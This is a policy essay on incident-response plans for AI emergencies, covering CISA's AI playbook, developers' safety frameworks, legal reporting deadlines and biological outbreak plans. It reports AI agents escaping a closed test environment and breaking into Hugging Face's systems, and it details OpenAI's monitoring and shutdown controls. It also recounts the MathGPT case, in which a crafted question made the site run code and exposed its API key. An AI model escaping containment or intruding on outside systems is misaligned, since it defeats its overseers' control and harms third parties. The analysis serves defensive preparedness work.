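The invented attack rises from Level 0 to Level 5 in little more than a day, and an AI agent attacking many hospitals at once could be faster. The draft sets no time limit for agreeing on a level, and each new finding may reopen the discussion. Even without AI, the first two days after an attack can bring confusion, communication problems and lost evidence, as CISA warned in 2022 guidance, according to the Greek news site ot.gr.

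Under PPD-41, the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies in advance the infrastructure operators for whom a cyber incident could be catastrophic for a region or the country. If a significant incident affects one of them, agencies must form a coordination group, so nobody has to decide during the emergency whether to form one. This resembles a pre-authorised action, but it only brings officials together. The hospitals and the supplier still decide whether to disconnect the scheduling software. They can do so at any severity level, and need not wait for a federal grade before containing the intrusion.

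The developer of the model the criminals are using might be able to stop the attack faster than anyone else by closing the criminals' accounts. It would fit the draft's description of technology companies that may have "relevant capabilities to disrupt threat actors". But someone first has to identify the model, and hospitals see only the intruder's activity on their own machines. Developers therefore need a way to search their records for signs of the attack as soon as CISA or the FBI calls.

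Investigators might then want the accounts left open for a few hours to watch the criminals, while the hospitals want them closed at once. The directive tells agencies to balance the investigation against restoring normal operations, and the draft has the lead agencies decide the timing together. Neither document binds the developer, because the plan is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. I think agencies and developers should settle this case in advance, perhaps with a rule that accounts close immediately once patients are in danger.

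A control incident would fit this division of work even less well. Threat response consists largely of identifying and pursuing the perpetrators. If an AI agent broke into the hospitals on nobody's behalf, the FBI would have no criminal to look for, at least at first. The developer would hold the best evidence and might also be under investigation. Its lawyers might object to sharing everything as quickly as its engineers would want.

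### What the AI playbook asks companies to share

The national plan depends on companies reporting what they see. CISA published guidance on such reporting for AI systems in the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of 14 January 2025. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the playbook is for companies that provide, develop or adopt AI, and covers voluntary sharing with CISA and other partners through the JCDC. CISA also intends the playbook's categories of useful information to help critical infrastructure operators outside the JCDC.

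The playbook adapts the usual legal definition of a cyber incident to AI. It defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, jeopardises or is about to jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, another system that the AI system enables or creates, or the information on either.

This definition works well when AI is the target. If someone plants false notes in the memory of a hospital's AI assistant, the integrity of an AI system is clearly at risk. In the invented attack on hospitals, AI is the attackers' tool and the scheduling software is ordinary software, so on a plain reading the attack is not an AI cybersecurity incident. An agent that leaves its developer's systems and enters someone else's server is also hard to classify, because the server has nothing to do with AI. Both would still be cyber incidents under PPD-41,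 and companies can report them to CISA in the usual way. But a company that searches the AI playbook for instructions during such an incident could lose time.

CISA provides two checklists. The first is for sharing information before anything has clearly gone wrong, and covers signs such as suspicious activity around an AI system. The second is for a known incident or vulnerability. It covers details such as what happened, how it was discovered, which AI systems it affected, what technical traces the attacker left and how the company has responded.

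CISA shows how to fill in the incident checklist using a real 2023 case involving MathGPT, a public website that answered mathematics questions. The site used OpenAI's GPT-3 model to turn each question into a short program, which it then ran. A user found that a question worded in a certain way could make the site run other code. This exposed the key to the site's paid GPT-3 account, and could have let an attacker run up its bill or crash the site. The developers replaced the key and began filtering questions.

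If this incident had been reported only as a wrong output from the model, the report would have left out the exposed key, which was the urgent problem. It would also have left out the weakness in how the website used the model. Other sites built the same way might share that weakness, and CISA could warn them only if the report described the design.

MathGPT is an easy case, though, because it involved one small website, the cause was known, and the repair was finished before anyone filled in the checklist. A hospital in the first hour of an attack could complete perhaps three or four lines of it. CISA's general advice to report at once and update later suits that situation better than the completed example does. A second example, with most lines blank and a note of when the next update is due, would give beginners a more realistic model.

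### What CISA does with a report

CISA first checks the information a company reports and compares it with what it already knows. It can then warn affected organisations, pass technical details to other agencies and partners, work with the supplier on a fix, or publish guidance. The company can use standard markings to limit how widely its information may be shared.

The right action may depend on what a hospital reports. If it reports the server that sent false notes to its assistant, CISA can give other hospitals the address to block. If it reports a flaw in the assistant itself, the supplier has to hear first, because warning everyone before a repair is ready could help attackers. This leaves other hospitals exposed for longer.

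CISA steps up coordination when a problem needs several organisations to act together. Under the draft national plan, this decision is made in the detection phase, based partly on how many organisations are involved. For the MathGPT flaw, exchanging messages would have been enough. If the same flaw appeared in an assistant used by hundreds of hospitals, CISA might convene the supplier, the health department and several hospitals through the JCDC to develop a fix together.

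CISA's playbook describes what companies can expect after they send a report, but gives much less guidance on what to do before an answer arrives. It does not cover when an engineer should shut down a model, how to investigate an agent's actions or what to check before restoring service. CoSAI's sample playbooks cover more of this work, though they have gaps. A company needs both kinds of document, and the simplest way to combine them is to put CISA's incident checklist in the company's own playbook, at the step for notifying outsiders.

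### The two exercises of 2024

CISA held two tabletop exercises while preparing the playbook. In June 2024, more than 50 specialists from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, to talk through a response to a cyber incident involving an AI system. CISA used their discussion to begin the playbook. In September, the AI company Scale AI hosted the second exercise in San Francisco, which dealt with an attack in the financial sector. By then CISA had a draft to show participants.

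Together the exercises drew comments from about 150 people in US agencies, companies and foreign governments. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to learn how incidents involving AI systems differ from conventional ones, what information people could usefully share, how government and companies should contact each other, and where they could work together.

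A tabletop exercise suits those aims because participants can easily discover that a bank and its AI supplier each expect the other to call CISA, or that a checklist requires information nobody records. Such an exercise could not show how long CISA would take to pass on a warning.

CISA has said little about what the participants changed. On its exercise page, it promised an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook", but seven months after the first exercise it published an AI *Cybersecurity* Collaboration Playbook. The narrower name fits the document, which leaves out many of the ways AI can cause harm. CISA doesn't say whether the exercises prompted the change of name.

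Without a list of problems and corrections, outsiders can't tell whether the September group had trouble with something the June group had already raised. CISA could help by publishing a short after-action report with companies' names removed. The participation of 150 people is good evidence that specialists found the document reasonable, but weak evidence that it works, since many of them had helped to shape it and none had to use it under pressure.

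The much larger Cyber Storm exercises, which CISA runs about every two years, come closer to those conditions. Cyber Storm IX, in spring 2024, simulated attacks on cloud services, mainly in the food and agriculture sector. Many AI systems run on the same cloud services, so some of the practice should carry over. But the exercise did not focus on AI, and practice in recovering cloud accounts may not teach a team how to tell whether someone has tampered with a model.

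### Why the playbook is so narrow

The playbook excludes risks to human life and health, so it covers only part of a hospital's response. Suppose an attacker alters an AI system that reads X-rays, and it begins to miss tumours. The hospital should report the tampering to CISA, but it has to organise the search for patients who received wrong results separately, through its own safety procedures and, if the system is a regulated medical device, with the Food and Drug Administration.

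Similarly, CISA's draft national plan covers only the cyber part of an incident, because other arrangements already exist for damage to people and physical infrastructure. A cyber agency has no special knowledge of missed tumours, and a single document for every harm from AI would be very long. But the attack and the injuries come from the same fault. If the hospital's security team reports to CISA while its doctors report to a health regulator, the hospital's playbook should name someone to check that both are describing the same event.

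CISA's position also explains why participation is voluntary. The agency offers technical help to private companies on request, but they remain responsible for leading and paying for their own response. In its press release on the playbook, CISA describes the aim as voluntary sharing of information that others can act on. Companies may speak more freely to an agency that offers help than to one that might fine them.

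Under voluntary sharing, the companies with the most embarrassing incidents have the most reason to stay silent. A developer might also decide that an odd event inside its own systems is not yet an incident. Voluntary sharing is therefore likely to work better for outside threats, where every company gains from a warning, than for a developer's own mistakes. Developers' legal duties to report are separate from this playbook.

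CISA said it would update the playbook periodically, but it does not appear to have published a revised edition. AI agents have become far more capable since January 2025. The natural additions would be a checklist for incidents in which an agent exceeds its instructions, and a filled-in example involving an agent that has entered several companies' systems. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for adding AI to CISA's general 2021 playbooks, which may be a better place for the technical steps.

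### The law that protects companies when they share

Before a company sends technical details to the government, its lawyers will ask whether someone could use those details against it. To address this concern, the playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015 to distinguish it from the agency. The law protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats and defences. It also exempts that information from public-records requests and limits how regulators can use it.

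One rule requires companies to remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat. This is harder after an attack on an AI system than after an attack on an ordinary network. A list of hostile internet addresses contains few private details, but the record of an attack on a hospital's AI assistant may consist of conversations about patients with the attacker's words mixed in. The hospital can save time by practising the removal on old records, so that staff know what to cut and who approves the result.

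The protections have also become unreliable. Congress let the law expire on 30 September 2025, restored it that November until the end of January 2026, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. After that date, a company should check that Congress has renewed the law before relying on it. If the law has lapsed, companies can still report to CISA, but their lawyers may want to read each message first.

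That delay could undo much of what the checklists are meant to achieve. A company can reduce it by agreeing in advance on two versions of its first report, one for use while the law is in force and a shorter one for use if it is not. The shorter version might contain only the affected product, the attacker's IP addresses and a telephone number. Because it would include no customer data, an engineer could send it at any hour without waiting for a lawyer to review it.

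## What AI developers have written for their own emergencies

A government can ask an AI developer to close an attacker's accounts, but usually only the developer can stop its own model. The main public evidence of how a developer would do this is its safety framework, a policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous, which safeguards those capabilities require and, sometimes, what happens in an emergency. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published one.

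Any developer should expect certain emergencies. A thief might copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The safeguards on a model already in public use might fail badly. Or staff might discover during training that a model is more dangerous than they expected.

### Procedures, promises and gaps

OpenAI gives the fullest public account. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, summarises the company's internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan and Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. Alerts may come from monitoring software, an employee, a user, a regulator or a journalist. Staff then follow the safety plan to decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams contain the incident and look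 for its cause, and the company checks whether it has to tell the authorities.

These are the parts of a playbook, but OpenAI doesn't publish its severity levels, say who may withdraw a model from customers, or say how long any step may take. It also holds a retrospective only "if needed", whereas NIST recommends closing an incident with an after-action report.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, committed the company to "developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". In October 2024, Anthropic had already published more concrete descriptions of planned safeguards, which it called non-binding. If someone found a new way past a model's safeguards, staff would start work on a repair. If the repair was not ready, they would change the model's standing instructions to reinforce its limits, and human reviewers would handle unclear cases.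 Staff would also retrain the filters that check questions and answers, and test them before relying on them.

| Emergency | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen weights | A cybersecurity response plan exists, but the public summary has no steps specific to stolen weights | Non-binding 2024 plans for detecting a theft and handling alerts, with no steps for afterwards |
| Severe safeguard failure in a released model | A safety response plan exists, but the public summary has no rule for withdrawing a model | A non-binding 2024 outline of the repair, the stopgap and the referral to human reviewers |
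| Dangerous capability found during training | A published rule that the most dangerous capabilities require safeguards during development | A 2025 promise to reduce the risk promptly if the required safeguards are not ready |

Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks, as they stood in 2025, are clearest about dangerous capabilities found during development. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests and writes a response plan for a model after a worrying result. Meta commits to stop developing a model that reaches its critical level of risk and to restrict access to a small number of experts. Neither company sets out steps for a severe safeguard failure after release. Meta has also published the weights of many models for anyone to download, and it cannot withdraw them.

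All four companies write mostly about preventing the theft of model weights. OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models and requires more than one person to approve access. Anthropic's 2024 plans include fake weights as bait, which would make a good trigger for a response because nobody has a legitimate reason to open them. Once real weights are stolen, responders can't revoke them as they would a stolen key. They have to work out what the thief can now do and whom to warn, and these steps are the least visible part of the frameworks.

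OpenAI has given more thought to capabilities discovered in training. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, while one with Critical capability, which could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations that the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

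OpenAI first had to use the Critical level in August 2026, when staff testing an unreleased model called Astra could not rule out that it had reached that level for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the classification three weeks later in *Path to Astra*. The company's governance framework also describes treating a threshold as crossed when staff cannot rule it out. This is a sensible trigger, because proving that a model is dangerous may take weeks of testing.

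### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and addresses risks, and who is responsible.

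Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve in every area would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of their shortfall by doing what at least one competitor already does. The gap between this combined score and the median was widest in risk governance, where the two were 75% and 20%.

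Several of the weaknesses would matter in an emergency. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often leave unclear who makes the final decision. They also tend to promise to develop protective measures instead of specifying them beforehand, as Anthropic does in its 2025 wording on incident procedures. For the risk of losing control of a model, most companies describe open research questions, which would be little use to an engineer responding to an agent that has entered another company's servers.

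The median score among the twelve companies for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and only three other companies mentioned a similar role. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could have checked whether the company had implemented any emergency procedure written in its policy.

Stelling and colleagues scored only published text, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company is 18% prepared. They acknowledge that the text may not reflect what companies do. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and had to rely on their own judgement. A developer could therefore score badly despite having an excellent confidential plan, or score better than it deserves because it writes well. Their comparison with aviation is also demanding for such a young industry. I would still take the low scores seriously,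 because regulators increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account. Under California's AI safety law, SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy with a complete rewrite, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The company now publishes roadmaps with detailed safety goals and risk reports that estimate the combined risk from all its released models. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has chapters on recommendations for the industry, the roadmap, the risk reports and governance, but none on incidents. A risk report may help managers decide whether a model is safe enough to keep running, but staff handling an incident would need a different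 document.

Anthropic then made three smaller revisions by the end of May. In version 3.1, it clarified that it may pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require it. This removes a possible excuse for delay but does not specify when staff should pause. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 refined how Anthropic updates its account of a model's risks between scheduled reports, which it might need to do after an incident. The company also gave employees, who may well be the first to notice a problem, more ways to report possible breaches of the policy, including informal questions.

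OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds and its standards had to rise with the models' abilities. The announcement followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

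OpenAI's new working rules are more like a playbook than anything in the older frameworks. Staff halt a flagged process if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Under many playbooks, uncertainty leads to more meetings, but halting is the safer default when an agent may be doing harm in the meantime.

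OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also order a stop through a system called the Control Room. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the system cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI built this control into the shared infrastructure that runs its models, so research teams don't each have to build and test their own off switch.

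The 35-second figure covers only OpenAI's own research, which the company can stop without cutting off any customers. Halting a model that hospitals and banks depend on would be a harder decision. Monitoring also adds about a fifth to the computing power that the monitored work uses. These rules would be more dependable if OpenAI put them in the rewritten framework, because it can change a working practice without anyone outside noticing.

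### Drills promised, results missing

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, the Preparedness team was to "manage safety drills" and the Safety Advisory Group was to maintain a fast-track process for emergencies. The newer governance framework mentions neither, though OpenAI may still run drills.

None of the four developers appears to have published the results of a drill, including the scenario, response times and corrections. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the closest equivalent, in which OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their closed test environment and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging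 Face's systems.

If staff had then used the full 30 minutes allowed for checking an alert before ordering a stop, the agents would have stopped about an hour after their escape, with more than 29 hours to spare. That margin is encouraging, but it assumes that someone answers the alert and that the stop works as described.

The replay tested neither. OpenAI had also designed the monitoring after the incident, so it knew what kind of behaviour to look for. Agents in a recording also cannot change their behaviour when someone intervenes. The published result doesn't include how many false alarms the same settings would produce in an ordinary week. If there were dozens a day, tired staff might start to clear alarms without checking them properly.

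OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of its research systems. This tests the barriers harder than a replay does, but it doesn't show how people respond once a barrier has failed.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Developers also have to decide whom to tell, and when. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published in May, separates activities that people often confuse:

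| Activity | When | Who takes part | After a theft of weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information sharing | All the time, usually by choice | Companies, researchers and governments, in all directions | Describing the thief's methods to other developers |
| Incident reporting | After an event that meets a definition, usually by law | The company tells an authority | Notifying the regulator before the deadline |
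| Incident response | As soon as someone identifies the incident | The company's own teams, with outside help if needed | Closing the way in and finding out what the thief took |

A company may wrongly believe it has dealt with an incident because it has reported it. The Forum similarly warns governments that an authority that receives reports may lack the staff to act on them. It also advises against rules that automatically make an early warning shared with competitors a reportable incident, because companies would then share less.

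The Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. One permitted use of this information is to improve incident response plans by adding procedures for specific threats. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies but gives no examples.

The Forum also asks for reporting deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. If a law assumes that a company already knows the root cause, the first report will probably be wrong or late. The concern is fair, but the Forum's members have an interest in generous deadlines because they would have to file these reports. A law can address the concern by accepting a short first report and a fuller one later.

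### The deadlines a playbook must contain

OpenAI promises to send reports "within the required deadlines" but does not list them. A developer's internal playbook needs the actual numbers, because nobody should have to look them up during an incident:

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Who receives the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
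| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovering the risk | The police or another suitable authority |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred | The state of New York |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office |
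| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | The AI Office |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days | The AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The AI Office |
| US critical-infrastructure reporting law (CIRCIA) | Substantial cyber incident at an organisation the law covers | 72 hours after it reasonably believes the incident occurred | CISA |
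| CIRCIA | Ransom payment | 24 hours after paying | CISA |

The EU periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved. The code also requires updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act without undue delay, but isn't bound by the code's specific deadlines.

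CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, mainly concerns organisations that are attacked, such as hospitals and power companies. Its reporting duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect, so a company has to check whether it has.

The American rules may also change. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law that would build on those of California, New York and Illinois. A single federal deadline would simplify the playbook, but until Congress passes one, the company has to follow each state's law.

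### One theft against the clock

Suppose that in March 2027 a thief steals a model's weights from a Californian developer that also sells the model in New York and Europe and has signed the EU code. This hypothetical also involves a hospital that CIRCIA covers, and it assumes that CISA's rule is in force.

At 2 a.m. on Monday, 1 March, monitoring software flags a very large transfer from a server that holds model weights. The engineer on call cuts the connection, which the playbook allows her to do alone, and copies the access records. She doesn't yet know whether anything was stolen, but she writes down the time because lawyers will later need to establish when the company learned each fact.

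By nine o'clock, investigators have confirmed the theft of a complete copy of the weights. The company has five days to notify the EU's AI Office. In California, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the company does not have to report it there yet. Its lawyers are unsure whether a theft that has hurt nobody counts as one in New York. They decide to assume that it does, which gives the company until nine o'clock on Thursday to report it there.

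At 11 a.m. on Tuesday, a hospital in Sacramento realises that an intruder has locked its systems, and a patient is injured when a ward loses its monitors. The hospital has 72 hours to report to CISA. At 3 p.m., the FBI shows the developer that the attackers are using the stolen model and are still inside other hospitals. The theft has now led to an injury and more patients are in imminent danger, so the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority in California, as well as 15 days to file the ordinary report.

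At eight o'clock on Wednesday evening, the hospital pays a ransom, and has a day to report the payment. Put in order of due date, the reports look like this:

| Report | Who files it | Clock starts | Due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, imminent danger | Developer | Tuesday 15:00 | Wednesday 15:00 |
| New York | Developer | Monday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 |
| CISA, ransom payment | Hospital | Wednesday 20:00 | Thursday 20:00 |
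| CISA, cyber incident | Hospital | Tuesday 11:00 | Friday 11:00 |
| EU, theft of weights | Developer | Monday | Saturday 6 March |
| California, ordinary report | Developer | Tuesday | Wednesday 17 March |
| EU, serious harm to health | Developer | Tuesday | Wednesday 17 March |

The developer's most urgent report became necessary a day and a half after the theft. If staff worked through the reports in the order of events, they would get to this one too late. It is better for one person to keep the list of deadlines and revise it whenever investigators learn something new. If the hospital had been in Dublin and the damage irreversible, the EU's two-day deadline would also have applied.

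On Wednesday afternoon the developer probably still won't know how the thief got in. Its first report can give the time of the theft, the name of the model, what the model can do and a telephone number that somebody will answer. In this example the FBI already knows about the attack, but the developer should confirm that this satisfies the 24-hour rule and not assume that one agency will pass the message to another.

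### Models that nobody can recall

Even if every report arrives on time, the thief still has the model. The developer can close accounts on its own service, but the stolen copy runs on machines it does not control. The same problem arises when a developer publishes a model's weights and somebody later discovers that the model has a dangerous capability.

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI called on the US government to prepare "coordinated playbooks" for containing dangerous AI systems already in circulation, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026). OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises the aim as limiting the harm from dangerous or uncontrolled systems. Another idea in the list would have companies report failures, misuse and near-misses to the authorities.

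OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would be in charge. *Policy Analysis*, a commentary on a personal website, objects that the proposal does not include any government authority that could act without the companies' cooperation. The government would then need a developer's help to contain that developer's own product. The source is obscure, but the objection is good. A playbook that doesn't establish who has the authority to decide fails when people disagree, and a developer might well disagree with a government about whether its model is dangerous enough to contain.

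Better-known critics have made related points about the whole paper. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that OpenAI's paper gives companies responsibility for testing a model before release and gives the public most of the responsibility afterwards. Soribel Feliz, a former US Senate adviser, told Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, that the ideas were not wrong but that there was a gap between naming solutions and building the mechanisms to achieve them. But Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that has often opposed OpenAI, considered the paper a real improvement on earlier ones and liked its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting.

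OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents its ideas as early and exploratory, a starting point for discussion. According to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have since introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress, which includes a new emergency shutdown power. The bill might supply some of the missing authority.

Legal authority would help only with copies that somebody can find. A government could order a website to remove a model's weights or a cloud company to stop running the model, but neither order would reach a private machine in another country. A useful containment playbook would therefore name who may issue each order but focus mainly on protecting the people the model could harm. For the stolen model in the example, that would mean warning other hospitals and helping software suppliers repair the flaws it can exploit,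 since neither step needs the thief's cooperation.

### What outsiders cannot check

Developers have good reason to keep parts of their plans secret, because a thief would benefit from knowing which alerts make staff cut a connection and which servers they watch less closely. Anthropic gives this reason for describing its security plans only in general terms. California lets developers remove material from their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

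As a result, nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that its two response plans contain usable instructions, or that a deputy answers when the person in charge is asleep. Outsiders also can't verify the 35-second figure, or whether it still holds when thousands of agents are running at once. California keeps incident reports out of public records. Starting in 2027, its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined information each year, so readers won't be able to tell which company responded late.

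Some of the secrecy is hard to justify on security grounds. OpenAI has published its 30-minute limit for alerts, so it evidently believes some response times can be public. A developer could also publish the date of its last drill, the general type of emergency it rehearsed, the time from the first alert to the first action, and how many corrections are overdue. None of these would help a thief much. An independent auditor could read the confidential plan, watch an unannounced drill and publish a short opinion on whether staff followed the plan.

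## Biological incident plans and the part AI developers play in them

An AI developer is likely to get the first alert when someone steals its model's weights, but a doctor may be the first to notice an outbreak that someone used a model to help cause. The developer may not learn of its model's role for weeks. Health officials then run most of the response, under plans they wrote for natural epidemics and terrorism. CISA's AI playbook leaves out risks to life and health, so responders have to rely on these older plans to care for patients.

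The main US plan is FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), which replaced a 2017 edition. It sets out how federal agencies organise themselves for a biological incident of any cause. The latest addition, FEMA's *Biologically Derived Toxins Addendum to the Biological Incident Annex* (2025), covers poisons that living things produce. White House officials had a more practical guide from 2016, the National Security Council's *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats*. It lists the questions to ask at each stage of an outbreak and which agency should answer each one.

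### Who is in charge of an outbreak

State and local governments hold most of the legal powers in an outbreak, and private hospitals treat most of the patients. A county health department normally investigates the first cluster of cases. If it needs federal help, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leads the public-health side. If the outbreak may have been deliberate, the FBI leads a criminal investigation at the same time. FEMA also helps lead the response when the president declares an emergency or major disaster under the Stafford Act, the law that releases federal disaster money. The State Department deals with foreign governments.

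The annex divides an incident into phases. Phase 1 comes before the federal response and runs from normal operations (1a) through an elevated threat (1b) to a credible threat (1c). Phase 2 is the response and Phase 3 the recovery. Phase 2 begins when agencies formally start to coordinate, so the trigger is somebody's decision and not a number of cases. The head of HHS's preparedness office, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, makes that decision after consulting other agencies. FEMA lists the things to weigh, which include:

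- how the disease spreads and whom it harms most
- whether drugs or vaccines exist and can reach people
- whether similar illness has appeared at the same time in places far apart
- whether HHS has used up its own people and supplies

A numerical trigger would be easier to apply but would often be wrong, since a hundred cases of seasonal influenza need no federal response and a single case of smallpox would be a world emergency. Relying on judgement, however, lets an unsure official wait without breaking any rule. FEMA partly makes up for this by letting each agency take emergency action within its own legal powers before anyone has agreed on a joint response. National Security Council staff can also call the agencies together at short notice to compare what they know about a possible incident.

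Coordination can start as a weekly meeting with no dedicated staff. If the outbreak grows, HHS forms a Unified Coordination Group, which organises its work under six headings: characterising the threat, controlling the spread, caring for people who need food or shelter, keeping hospitals running, developing drugs and vaccines, and restoring essential services.

### The questions in the 2016 playbook

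The National Security Council wrote its playbook after the Ebola epidemic of 2014. One half covers outbreaks abroad and the other covers outbreaks in the United States. The domestic half has firmer triggers than the annex:

| Stage | Trigger | Examples of questions | Examples of decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elevated threat | One human case, anywhere in the world, of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic | How severe is the disease? Is there evidence of deliberate intent? | Where do states need federal help to prepare? Who will be the trusted spokesperson? |
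| Credible threat | Several confirmed human cases anywhere, or a significant potential for a public health emergency | Is testing keeping up? How well are officials tracing contacts? | Who pays? Should HHS declare an emergency now, and if not, what would change that? |
| Initial response | Efficient, sustained spread between people anywhere, or a declared public health emergency | How much confidence is there in the case numbers? | Which staff, tests and protective equipment must the government send? |

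The later stages begin when cases exceed a state's resources, and then when cases keep rising and disrupt essential services for a long time. By then officials are deciding whether to open the national medical stockpile and whether to order manufacturers to put government contracts first.

The best entries require officials who decide not to act to consider what would change that decision. An official who decides against declaring a disaster must say what would trigger a declaration later, and one who finds that health workers have enough protective equipment must ask what would signal that it is running out. This makes it harder to postpone a decision and then forget it. The playbook also discourages some early action, advising that border screening is rarely appropriate at the elevated stage because it can disrupt travel and trade and hamper the response in the affected region.

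Novel coronaviruses are on the playbook's list of pathogens of concern, so anyone can check its triggers against the events of 2020. China identified a new coronavirus in early January and confirmed on 20 January that it was spreading between people. The United States found its first case at about the same time. The HHS secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January, so by that date at the latest the country had reached the stage when the playbook calls for decisions on tests and protective equipment. The president declared a national emergency six weeks later, on 13 March.

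### Whether anyone used it

The playbook was marked "Not for public distribution" and became public when Politico released it in March 2020. Former officials told Politico that the Obama administration had briefed Trump officials on the document in 2017, but that the Trump administration did not use it. A National Security Council official replied that the playbook was dated, that newer biodefence policies had superseded it, and that the government was following a more detailed plan. In May the Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell, claimed that the Obama administration had left no plan, then withdrew the claim within days. The White House press secretary, Kayleigh McEnany, called the playbook insufficient and pointed to the Trump administration's own planning, including a large exercise in August 2019.

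The two sides mostly agree on the facts. The playbook existed, the incoming administration knew about it, and officials did not work from it in 2020. They disagree on whether the newer plans were better. The exercise McEnany cited is poor support for her case, because HHS concluded from it that the government's two current pandemic plans did not describe how the federal response would be organised with HHS in the lead.

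It is much harder to show that the playbook would have saved lives. It gives officials questions to answer, and they can answer them late or badly. It was also meant to complement the same federal plans that the exercise showed to be inadequate. Its main benefit in January 2020 would probably have been to put testing, funding and protective equipment on senior officials' agenda some weeks earlier.

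### When an outbreak may be a crime

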